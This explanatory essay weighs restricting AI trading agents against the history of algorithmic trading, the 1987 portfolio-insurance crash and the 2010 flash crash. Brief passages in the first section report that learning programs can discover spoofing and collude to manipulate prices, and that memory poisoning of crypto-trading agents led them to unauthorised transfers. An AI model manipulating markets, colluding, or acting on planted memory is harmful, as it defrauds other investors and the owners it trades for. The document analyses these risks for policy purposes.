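# Should machines that trade on their own be restricted? The lessons of automated stock trading

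## How machines trade today and what restricting them could mean

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders by rules that people wrote. Such programs now place most orders on large stock markets. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second and holds positions only briefly. An AI trading agent chooses its own trades, either by learning from results or by reasoning with a language model (the technology behind chatbots), and can also place the orders. Trading firms have used learning programs for years, and ordinary customers began using them later. Since 2026, the US broker Robinhood has offered accounts in which a customer's AI agent can trade. Whether regulators should restrict such agents, and whether an agent that has earned trust should still face limits, depends partly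 on what machines already do in the market and which rules already apply to them.

### Orders, market makers and large purchases

An investor who wants shares sends an order to a broker. The broker routes it to an exchange, to an alternative trading system (a private venue that also matches buyers with sellers) or to a market maker that trades away from the exchanges. Staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describe this routing in a report on the market events of early 2021. An exchange keeps an order book for each security, a list of the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. Trading through order books, called "on-book" trading, made up about 75 to 80% of share trading volume in the European Union between 2022 and 2025, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026).

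Suppose the book for a share holds offers to sell 500 shares at $20.01, 800 at $20.02 and 900 at $20.03, and the best offer to buy is at $19.99. The two-cent gap between the best prices is the spread. An investor can send a limit order, which names the worst price they will accept and waits in the book if nobody will trade at it, or a market order, which trades immediately at the best prices available. A market order to buy 2,000 shares takes all 500 at $20.01, all 800 at $20.02 and 700 at $20.03. The buyer pays an average of a little over $20.02, and the cheapest remaining offer is two cents higher than before. Liquidity is how much an investor can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far, and this book has little of it.

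A market maker continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. Buying 100 shares at $19.99 and selling them at $20.01 brings in $2. The market maker risks losing money when it trades with someone who knows more. If the seller has already seen bad news, the market maker may pay $19.99 for shares that are about to be worth $19.50. On 100 shares, that is a loss of $49, about what 25 ordinary round trips earn. Traders call this adverse selection. To avoid it, market makers revise and cancel their offers all day, which a program can do much faster than a person. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, argues in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that learning models which forecast short-term price moves reduce the risk further, so that market makers can offer narrower spreads and stay in the market on volatile days.

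A pension fund that bought 1,000,000 shares with a single market order would use up every offer in the order book and pay much higher prices for the later shares. Its broker therefore hands the purchase to a program that splits it into smaller orders. A common rule is to buy a fixed fraction of the trading volume. If that fraction is p and other investors trade N shares in some interval, the program buys N × p/(1 − p) shares. At 10%, it buys one share for every nine that the others trade.

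Suppose a program is set to buy 1 million shares of a company in a day, keeping its purchases to 10% of the shares traded. If 10 million shares change hands that day, including the program's own purchases, it buys the full million. It might buy 150,000 shares in a busy first half hour, when 1.5 million trade, and 40,000 in a slow half hour around midday, when 400,000 trade. In a minute when 20,000 shares trade, it buys 2,000, perhaps in ten orders of 200. At that size the whole purchase takes 5,000 orders, and no person decides on any of them. People choose the company, the total, the 10% and any ceiling on the price beforehand. If only 8 million shares trade, the program finishes the day with 800,000. If nobody set a ceiling, it keeps buying a tenth of the volume whatever the price.

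Other traders can also exploit regular buying. The AFM describes how an adaptive program can detect a fund's steady buying, buy ahead of it and push up the price the fund pays for the rest of its order. Brokers therefore have an incentive to make their programs less predictable, and newer programs learn to vary the pace of trading with current liquidity and volatility instead of keeping to a schedule.

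### How much trading is automated

Any estimate of how much trading is automated depends on what counts as automated. EU law counts a trade as algorithmic if a computer determines a parameter of the order, such as whether to send it or its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes orders to an exchange or only alerts a human trader to an opportunity does not count. High-frequency trading must meet three further tests: equipment built to cut delay, no human involvement in individual orders, and a high rate of messages. A high rate means an average of at least two messages per second in one security or four per second across all securities on a venue.

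ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) gives the fullest official count that uses these definitions, based on 2018 and 2019 figures from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. An earlier ESMA study, which the law firm CMS summarised in *ESMA* (2014), covered 100 stocks in a single month. In the newspaper *Business Standard*, Mampatta (2026) reports data from India's National Stock Exchange on how orders arrive.

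| Market and period | Estimate | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU shares, 2018–2019 | about 60% | high-frequency trading, as a share of trading (ESMA) |
| EU shares, 2018–2019 | 50–70% | high-frequency trading, as a share of the volume of orders, traded or not (ESMA) |
| EU bonds, third quarter of 2019 | about 80% | algorithmic trading other than high-frequency, at its peak (ESMA) |
| EU derivatives, fourth quarter of 2019 | about 30% | all algorithmic trading, as a share of trades (ESMA) |
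| EU shares, May 2013 | 24–43% | high-frequency trading, as a share of value, by different methods (CMS) |
| Indian shares, financial year 2026 | about 25% | turnover still passing through human dealers, down from over 60% in 2015 (Mampatta) |

The 2013 range comes from one set of stocks in one month, so the choice of method alone nearly doubled the answer. The later 60% therefore shouldn't be read as a continuation of the same trend. EU bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until 2019, and the sudden jump after that could come from a few venues changing how they trade or report. In derivatives, people made most of the trades while programs entered most of the orders. ESMA suggests this is probably because market makers quote constantly and most of their quotes never lead to a trade. The Indian figure measures the decline of dealers rather than the rise of algorithms, since customers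 who place orders on their phones also bypass dealers.

The United States has no comparable official number. High-frequency trading has no precise legal definition there, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) pointed out, so any estimate of its share depends on the definition used. In 2020, the SEC's staff described the use of algorithms as "pervasive", as quoted in Reg Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*.

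None of these counts separates programs that follow written rules from programs that learn. Researchers cannot easily separate them either, since no data show which traders use which algorithms, so the available evidence is indirect. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) reports that the share of AI content in patent applications for algorithmic trading, which reflects what firms hope to build, rose from 19% in 2017 to over 50% in every year since 2020. In the same month, the IMF found that exchange-traded funds run by AI held less than $1 billion, a tiny part of the market, and that most firms it consulted were uncomfortable with AI trading without human oversight. By April 2026, the AFM described machine learning in algorithmic trading as widespread, but fully autonomous trading by AI agents as "not widespread".

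### Three kinds of machine trader

The familiar kind of trading program follows written rules, as the volume-splitting program above does. Anyone with the code can work out which order it will send in given conditions, but not how the market will respond.

A program that learns a strategy starts with a goal, such as making the highest profit or completing a purchase at the lowest cost. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the program estimates how well each possible action serves that goal in each state of the market. It tries an action, revises the estimate based on the result, and gradually moves from experimenting to repeating whatever has worked best. People write the goal and the learning procedure, and the program develops the strategy through trials. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the finance economist Goldstein distinguishes these programs from earlier automation because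 they find strategies that the people deploying them would not have envisioned.

A language-model agent acts on a plain instruction from a customer, such as "Put $300 a month into companies that build power grids, and sell anything that falls by a fifth." The customer doesn't specify a company, price or time of day. The agent looks for candidate companies, reads company filings and news, decides what counts as building power grids, and sends orders to the broker through a software connection.

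Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides such a system into four layers: one takes in data, one reasons, one forms a proposed trade, and the last executes the trade under controls. The model that Gong builds on this keeps the proposal apart from the order that reaches the market:

q = Λ(D; A, S)

Here D is the agent's proposal, A is how far the agent may act without approval, S is how well people can observe it and step in, and q is the resulting trade. The function Λ represents everything between the proposal and the trade, such as approval steps, position limits and emergency stops. Two agents with identical proposals can therefore make very different trades. Most restrictions that a regulator or broker can impose change Λ without changing how the agent reasons.

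Gong's history of financial automation runs from rule-following to machine-learning to agentic systems, close to the division used here. But Gong's machine-learning systems mostly produce forecasts for people to act on, while Goldstein's learning programs place trades themselves. The kinds also mix in practice. For example, a language model may pick the company and a rule-following program may buy the shares, taking 10% of the trading volume.

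### The argument from precedent

The simplest case against restricting AI agents starts from the pension fund's 5,000 orders.

1. Computers already make very large purchases, and no person approves the individual orders.
2. Regulators, exchanges and investors accept this.
3. An AI agent that buys shares does the same thing: it sends orders through a broker to the same order book.
4. Regulators should treat like cases alike.
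5. So AI agents need no special restriction.

Machine trading is accepted, and there are reasons for that. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. The case for accepting machine trading still has two weak points.

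Regulators accept machine trading with conditions. In the EU, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator, describe its systems on request and meet rules on its organisation and controls. High-frequency firms also need authorisation. Exchanges' duties include testing, trading halts and limits on the ratio of orders to completed trades. In 2026 ESMA issued a briefing to national supervisors on checks before trading, governance, testing and the use of AI in trading algorithms, because supervisors' practices had diverged. China has tightened its rules too. According to China Daily's *CSRC chairman outlines strengthening oversight of algorithmic trading* (2026), the head of the country's securities regulator called algorithmic trading an important method in major markets and promised closer supervision, citing the large number of individual investors in China.

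Despite this objection, the precedent can still support putting AI agents under the same rules as other programs. It cannot show that they should trade unrestricted, since no machine trader on these markets does. But those rules assume a firm with engineers, a testing procedure and someone watching the screens, and a retail customer with an agent has none of these. For now, such customers trade through brokers. The AFM notes that the brokers' role, together with exchanges' controls on access, keeps agents from reaching the market directly. Much therefore depends on the checks the broker runs.

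The claim that an AI agent does the same thing as existing programs is also weak. Their orders look the same to the exchange, but they come about differently. A learning program may find that a forbidden practice is profitable. The AFM gives a hypothetical example of spoofing, the placing of orders to create a false appearance of demand or supply. A program with shares to sell might learn that placing buy orders first pushes the price up. In simulated markets, however, Goldstein and colleagues found that learning programs came to collude and manipulate prices without communicating.

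Language-model agents have a different kind of weakness. They act on text, so other people can manipulate them by writing text that they read, which isn't possible with a program that only counts volume. The AFM cites research in which attackers planted false records in the stored memory of crypto-trading agents and led them to make unauthorised transfers.

Agents may also behave too much alike. Herding occurs when many traders make the same trade at the same time, either because they copy each other or because they react alike, which is the concern here. In Gong's model, trades grow more similar as agents respond to the same signals and depend on the same suppliers, and less similar as their models and data diverge. Gong has not tested that prediction on market data. The AFM reports that in April 2025, a false post about a pause in US tariffs swung the S&P 500 share index from a loss of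 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes. It attributes the swing partly to trading models that took in the rumour. People read the post too, so the swing alone does not show how much of it the machines caused.

The IMF judged in 2024 that most uses of AI in markets extended older statistical methods, which suggests that AI trading differs from earlier automated trading in degree rather than in kind. That judgement is now dated for language-model agents. The more useful test is probably how much a supervisor can learn by inspecting a system before it trades. A supervisor can read a written rule, but can only sample the behaviour of a system that follows a learned strategy or a plain instruction, and the sample may miss the conditions that matter most.

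Defenders of the precedent can reply that none of this calls for rules about AI. In their view, rules should govern conduct, whatever the technology. Spoofing harms other investors in the same way whether a person, a script or a language model does it, and a rule written for one technology goes out of date when that technology does. Regulators largely share this view. The AFM holds firms fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex, and the IMF thought existing rules already covered many of the risks.

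The reply works well against rules that single out AI because of its name. It works less well where misconduct is defined by a state of mind. Authorities have traditionally looked for communication or intent before acting against collusion, and Goldstein argues that programs can reach the same result with neither. A rule about conduct would then have to define the offence by its effect on prices. Applying the same rules to people and machines also doesn't settle how strict those rules should be, since a cap on order size that applies to both is still a restriction.

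### Forms of restriction and meanings of trust

"Restricting" machine traders can mean at least seven things, which differ in when they take effect and whom they burden.

- A ban forbids a practice, such as spoofing, or a whole class of trader.
- Prior approval makes a firm or its algorithm pass a check by a regulator, exchange or broker before it trades.
- Size limits cap an order, a position or total exposure. A pre-trade limit does this automatically, by blocking an order above a set size, price or exposure before it reaches the market.
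- Halts act once trouble has started. A circuit breaker stops trading in one security or the whole market after a large price move, and a kill switch stops a single trading system and cancels its waiting orders at once.
- Fees and delays leave every strategy legal but make some less profitable, for instance through a charge on cancelled orders or a "speedbump" that holds incoming orders for a moment.
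- Human sign-off requires a person to approve trades, or those above some threshold. A person can approve the purchase of 1,000,000 shares but can hardly review the 5,000 orders that carry it out.
- Liability leaves the machine free to trade and makes a person or company pay for the harm.

These combine easily. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents acting alone inside fixed limits and people handling the exceptions.

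Where to set the limits depends partly on trust. The AFM foresees a market in which trusted AI systems deal with opaque ones, and proposes more predictable and proportionate supervision for well-governed systems and closer scrutiny for the rest. But people call a system "trusted" for quite different reasons.

Sometimes they mean it has passed tests. A test covers only the conditions its designers thought of, and the AFM warns that markets under stress depart from the historical patterns firms use to train and check their models. Retraining can also undo safeguards that were in place when an earlier version passed.

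Sometimes they mean that the system has a good record. Ten thousand trades without an accident are evidence, but mostly about how the system behaves on days like those when it made the trades. A learning program may also change its behaviour as its data change, even if nobody touches the code, in which case its record partly reflects how it used to behave.

Trusting a trading agent can also mean trusting that someone is accountable for it. The AFM suggests that every agent able to place or cancel an order should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it, and that any agent it creates should inherit its regulatory status. An agent with a sponsor can still trade badly, but the sponsor has a reason to keep it under control. Injured parties know whom to pursue, though they can recover no more than the sponsor can pay.

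## Portfolio insurance in the crash of October 1987

In the 1980s, US pension funds and other large investors took up portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses on shares by selling them as prices fall. A computer program used a written rule to calculate how much of a fund to keep in shares at each price level, and the fund's adviser traded to match. According to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), such rules covered $60 to $90 billion of shares by October 1987. On 19 October, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall the rules caused.

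### A rule to sell as prices fall

A fund worth 100, for example, might have a floor of 80, the value it must not fall below. The 20 above the floor is its cushion. The fund's rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares, so it starts with 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the fund 94. The cushion is now 14, the target for shares is 42, and the fund must sell 12. If prices fall further, it sells more, and by the time its value reaches 80 it holds no shares. The fund falls below its floor only if share prices drop by more than a third before it can sell.

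More generally, when prices fall by r, a fund that holds m times its cushion in shares must sell a fraction (m − 1) × r of its shareholding, measured at the value before the fall. Here that is 2 × 10%, or 20% of the original 60. The formulas used in 1987 were more elaborate and came from option-pricing theory, but they gave similar results. The task force found that a typical one required sales of more than 20% after a 10% fall.

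For a single fund this is a reasonable plan. A pension fund has payments to meet and can bear only a limited loss, but it also wants to gain when shares rise. It could have bought put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, but according to McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, too few index puts traded in 1987 to protect portfolios of this size. Funds therefore copied the effect of a put by selling. Pension funds that adopted this protection typically took more risk, putting more of their money into shares because they thought they could sell quickly.

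The plan assumes that somebody will buy the shares at close to the current price. That holds for one fund selling 12, but if many funds follow similar rules, their sales lower the price, and the lower price requires more sales. If the first round of selling pushes prices down another 5%, the fund's remaining 42 in shares becomes 39.9, its cushion shrinks to 11.9 and its target to 35.7, so it must sell 4.2 more. The total fall depends on how much each round of selling moves the price. If every fall leads to sales that cause a further fall half as large, an initial 10% fall grows to about 20%. If each further fall is as large as the one before, prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or the funds run out of shares.

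If the smaller estimate of $60 billion is used, the 20% rule meant sales of $12 billion after a 10% fall. An average day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange was then worth about $10 billion. A supervisor who inspected any one fund's formula would have found nothing wrong with it, and the funds did not know how much the others would have to sell. The funds herded because they reacted alike, and the worry is that AI agents that share a model could do the same.

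Some people saw the danger beforehand. On 12 October 1987, a *Wall Street Journal* article reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (Carlson 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

### The fall on 19 October

Most insurers, as the firms that ran these strategies were called, sold index futures instead of shares. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so a fund that sells one offsets losses on the shares it still holds. Trading futures was quicker and cheaper than trading hundreds of different shares, and several insurers had permission to trade only futures.

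The futures traded in Chicago and the shares in New York, and index arbitrage linked the two markets. If heavy selling pushed the future down to 270 while the shares in the index still stood at 275, an arbitrageur could buy the future, sell the shares and earn roughly the difference. These trades supported the price of the future and lowered the price of the shares, so selling that began in Chicago soon reached New York.

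Prices started to slide on Wednesday 14 October, after the government announced a large trade deficit and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Some trading firms understood that the insurers still had to sell the rest and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

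| October 1987 | Change in the Dow Jones index, in points | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share of futures sales, leaving out market makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 | $0.5 billion | 14% |
| Thursday 15 | −57 | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Friday 16 | −108 | $2.1 billion | 26% |
| Monday 19 | −508 | $4.0 billion | 43% |
| Tuesday 20 | +102 | $2.8 billion | 38% |

On Monday morning, sellers so outnumbered buyers that New York's market makers delayed the opening of many shares. Carlson notes that at 10:00, shares that made up 30% of the value of the S&P 500 had not begun to trade. The published index still used Friday's prices for them, which made the futures look far cheaper than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares to exploit the gap, found that the shares opened much lower than they had expected, and rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Prices rallied for about an hour.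 The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange also traced such gaps to trading delays and late reporting.

From 11:40 to 14:00 the insurers sold futures worth about $1.3 billion and shares worth about $900 million, and the Dow fell by almost 9%. Then the New York exchange's automated order system fell behind. Arbitrageurs could no longer count on selling their shares promptly, so many of them stopped buying futures. Futures prices dropped far below share prices, which frightened off buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. It ended the day down 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*.

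Three portfolio insurers accounted for just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares sold in New York that day. Insurers also sold $4 billion of futures, which brought their share of all sales in the two markets to about 15%. The task force judged that they sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required. Insurers ran their models from time to time and traded in batches, and people decided when to send the orders. A fully automatic system would have sent orders to sell much more.

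### The dispute over blame

The task force said portfolio insurance played a leading part in the crash. In its account, the bad news started the fall, and portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds then sold without regard to price. The SEC was more cautious, concluding in 1988 that strategies using futures had made the fall faster and worse but were not its "sole cause".

Defenders of the strategy replied that the insurers' sales were far too small to have caused the crash. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market on 19 October, and asked how that could cut prices by 20%. Studies of individual companies suggested that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by about 1% at most, so the insurers' sales should have had little effect on prices.

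Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, argue that this reasoning fails for the market as a whole. They measure time by the pace of trading, which they estimate is about 225 times faster in the whole market than in a less liquid single share. By this measure, selling 5% of a day's trading volume in index futures is like selling 5% of the daily volume in such a share every day for 225 days. Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares over four days, two-thirds of an average day's trading in the two markets combined. The conventional view predicts that these sales would lower prices by 0.63%, while Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts about 17%. Prices actually fell 32% from Wednesday to the following Tuesday's low.

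That would make the insurers responsible for around half of the fall. The estimate is rough, since the formula is based on trades in individual shares between 2001 and 2005. For the crash of 1929, it predicts a fall of 46%, but the actual fall was 25%. Kyle had also worked on the task force's staff. Still, the calculation shows that the sales were not obviously too small to matter.

On Tuesday 20 October, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading index futures at 12:15, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 13:00, the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This timing is consistent with the view that the insurers' selling pushed prices down. But the halt also hid the very low futures prices that had been alarming other investors, so the rally doesn't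 isolate the effect of the insurers' selling.

The best evidence against blaming portfolio insurance for the crash comes from comparing countries. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets and found that 19 of them fell by more than 20% that month. The US fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Markets with computer-directed trading fell less, on average, than markets without it. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had responded to world price movements in earlier years, and once Roll accounted for this, trading arrangements explained little.

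A market could clearly crash without portfolio insurance, but it is harder to conclude that portfolio insurance did no harm in the United States. Several Asian markets fell before New York opened on 19 October. However, portfolio insurers had already sold heavily in the United States the previous week, and the US falls may have spread abroad. If so, the foreign markets are a poor guide to what would have happened without the insurers. Roll's category of computer-directed trading is also broader than portfolio insurance.

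The economist Robert Shiller put more weight on investors' mood. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey taken just after the crash, which found that about half of institutional investors and a third of individuals had been thinking or talking about the 1929 crash in the days beforehand. Only 5.5% of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling to stop a loss. Investors can sell when prices fall without using a computer, and Shiller suspected that many users of portfolio insurance would have done something similar without it.

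If so, a ban on the programs would have left much of the selling in place. But the survey counted institutions rather than the money they managed, and a handful of large insurers did most of the insured selling. Shiller also had no comparable survey from a calmer year, so nobody can say how unusual the talk of 1929 was. Overall, the evidence suggests that portfolio insurance made the US fall faster and deeper, but the case that it started the worldwide fall is much weaker.

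### The collar on program trading

The Los Angeles Times (1988) pointed out that none of the official reports recommending restrictions claimed that the restrictions would have prevented the crash. The task force proposed coordinated trading halts, and exchanges introduced market-wide halts after 1987. The New York Stock Exchange also placed a "collar" on program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a whole basket of shares at once.

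The first version, which the SEC approved in April 1988, limited the use of the exchange's automated order system after the Dow had moved 50 points in a day. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (1988), the US futures regulator, noted that it covered only index arbitrage. Share prices plunged again in October 1989, and the public blamed program trading. The exchange proposed a new version, but most comment letters opposed it, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*.

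The new collar took effect in 1990. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points from the previous close, an arbitrageur could sell shares in the S&P 500 only when their price was ticking upward. If a share had just dropped from $40.25 to $40, the arbitrageur had to wait for a buyer willing to pay more than $40. After a 50-point rise, an arbitrageur could buy only when the price was ticking downward. Both restrictions lapsed if the Dow came back to within 25 points of the previous close, but could take effect again later the same day.

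The collar did not restrict portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurers could still sell futures in Chicago or sell shares directly in New York, since neither counted as arbitrage. The task force had described arbitrage as a channel for selling pressure from elsewhere. There had also been a warning about restricting arbitrage on 20 October 1987, when the exchange barred brokers from using its automated system for arbitrage on their own accounts. Without the arbitrageurs' buying, futures fell 27% in a little over two hours.

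*Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997), the most detailed study of the collar, compared 39 occasions when it took effect between 1990 and 1993 with 27 earlier days when it would have done so. The collar cut the restricted arbitrage to 28% of the expected amount. On falling days, the typical one-minute movement in share prices shrank from 0.036% to 0.023%, while on the comparison days it grew from 0.031% to 0.039%, so short-term volatility fell by about half relative to those days.

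Much of this calm came from prices adjusting more slowly. After the collar took effect, about 7% of any gap between futures and share prices closed each minute, down from about 13% before. Share prices reached their new level in a longer series of small steps in the same direction, which looks less volatile minute by minute. Volatility in futures did not fall, and spreads on shares barely changed. These were also days of modest price movements, so they cannot show what the collar would have done in a crash.

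Later studies had mixed results. *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets* reports a small drop in intraday volatility. The drop was larger when prices were rising than when they were falling, the reverse of Overdahl and McMillan's pattern. Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, found that the collar did not stop volatility spreading from futures to shares.

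The fixed trigger also worked less well as the Dow rose. Fifty points was 2% of the Dow at 2,500 but less than 1% above 5,000. The collar took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007), the official notice of its repeal. In 1999 the exchange raised the trigger to 2%. Brokers who commented on that change wanted the rule abolished, while another commenter warned the SEC that loosening it would increase arbitrage and volatility.

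The exchange dropped the collar in late 2007. It had come to believe that the rule neither restrained nor increased volatility, and that prices were as likely to turn around without it. It also saw little sense in restricting one strategy when the number of others had grown so much in 20 years. Firms still had to report their program trades, including index arbitrage.

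## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share-index futures lost more than 5% in under five minutes and regained most of it within half an hour. No economic news explained either movement. The official account begins with one company using one program to carry out a single sale, whereas in 1987 many funds had sold by similar rules over several days. The flash crash led US exchanges to limit how far a share's price can move within minutes. These limits, like the older market-wide halts, apply to every order, whether it comes from a person, a program with fixed rules or an AI agent.

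### The sale of 75,000 contracts

Staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The E-mini trades only electronically, and one contract was then worth about $55,000.

Share prices had been falling since the morning amid fears about Greece's debts, and buyers had grown cautious. The value of waiting offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early in the day to about $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. in New York.

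At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration, and finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using human traders and several programs that took account of price and time.

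At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, other short-term traders and some long-term investors. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market, as in 1987. But high-frequency traders do not keep what they buy for long. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 contracts, and then sold about 2,000 of them while the company's program was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

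With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. By 2:45:28, waiting offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, found that the last drop took about half a second. Sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 points, or more than 1%, and the spread widened from its usual 0.25 points to 6.5.

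An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It takes effect when stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level) would trigger one another and move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 points. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. The price steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise.

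The company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the rest, more than half of the total, at a faster rate while the price was recovering. So the sale alone cannot explain the depth of the fall. The supply of buyers mattered as much, and the pause gave buyers time to return.

Many individual shares were still falling. Market makers had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but when many of them stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. Market orders to sell were then matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent, which market makers posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least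 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, many of which came from small investors whose stop orders had turned into market orders. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

Linking a sale to trading volume usually makes sense because a busy market can absorb more. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If rapid resale lifts the volume to 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

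A simple model shows when this gets out of control. Suppose unrelated trading comes to B contracts a minute, the program sells S, and each contract it sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. The volume is then B + kS, and the program's next sale is:

0.09 × (B + kS)

With B at 10,000 and k at 5, sales per minute rise from 900 to 1,305 and then to 1,487, and level off at about 1,640. If k is above 11, sales grow by a larger amount each minute until the order is complete.

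Before the pause, the program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute. At 9% of trading volume, that implies a total of about 30,000 contracts a minute. Nobody can say exactly how much of that volume the program caused, since worried investors were also trading heavily.

A minimum price would have broken the loop, because the program would have stopped selling as the E-mini fell. A cap on sales per minute would have slowed the loop. Either limit would have left some of the company's shares unprotected for longer, which is a real risk on a day of falling prices. A person could have weighed that risk, but the program had no instruction to account for it.

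Waddell & Reed, the company behind the sale, denied that its trades had disrupted the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs such sales easily. Its own earlier sale supports the claim about normal conditions. The 1% figure is less relevant, since most of that day's trading happened when the company wasn't selling. Kyle and Obizhaeva, whose formula attributes about half of the 1987 fall to portfolio insurers, predict a much smaller drop from the 2010 sale than actually occurred. They suggest that selling so quickly made the temporary fall worse.

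### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the best test of that view. It uses the futures exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which show which of more than 15,000 accounts was on each side of a trade.

The researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any moment as intermediaries. An intermediary's closing position over the three days before the crash had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could vary only slightly. The researchers classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 189 on an average day, as market makers. Accounts that ended a day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume counted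 as long-term buyers or sellers.

On the three earlier days the high-frequency group accounted for 34% of trading volume, but it never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups bought as prices fell on 6 May, but neither could absorb an order to sell 75,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of this excess, and many of them were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

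The researchers compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. The market makers' pattern changed significantly during the crash, but the high-frequency group's stayed much the same as on the previous three days, even when the group sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause.

High-frequency traders are quick to take the last offers at a price that is about to change. On the ordinary days they made 34% of all purchases that took up a waiting offer to sell, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before a price rise. Their selling followed the same pattern before price falls. This resembles "quote sniping", in which a fast trader takes a slower trader's offer before the slower one can withdraw it. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding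 immediate trades ahead of others.

The published version is more careful and makes no causal claim from the link between holdings and prices. The data also cover only completed trades in a single contract, so they leave out cancelled orders and all activity in individual shares. Still, the finding that the programs' trading pattern did not change is useful for judging how far to trust them. They had a record of ordinary days and did not malfunction on 6 May, but the same behaviour became more harmful when conditions changed.

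### Other explanations

Other researchers stress different parts of the day. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs, hours before the crash, that market makers were trading at a disadvantage against better-informed traders. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and a large exchange-traded fund on the same index may have broken down, which would have kept arbitrageurs from bringing in new buyers. The data company Nanex doubted the official account of the sale and argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen contradict Nanex, having found that half of the seller's sell orders were limit orders and half market orders.

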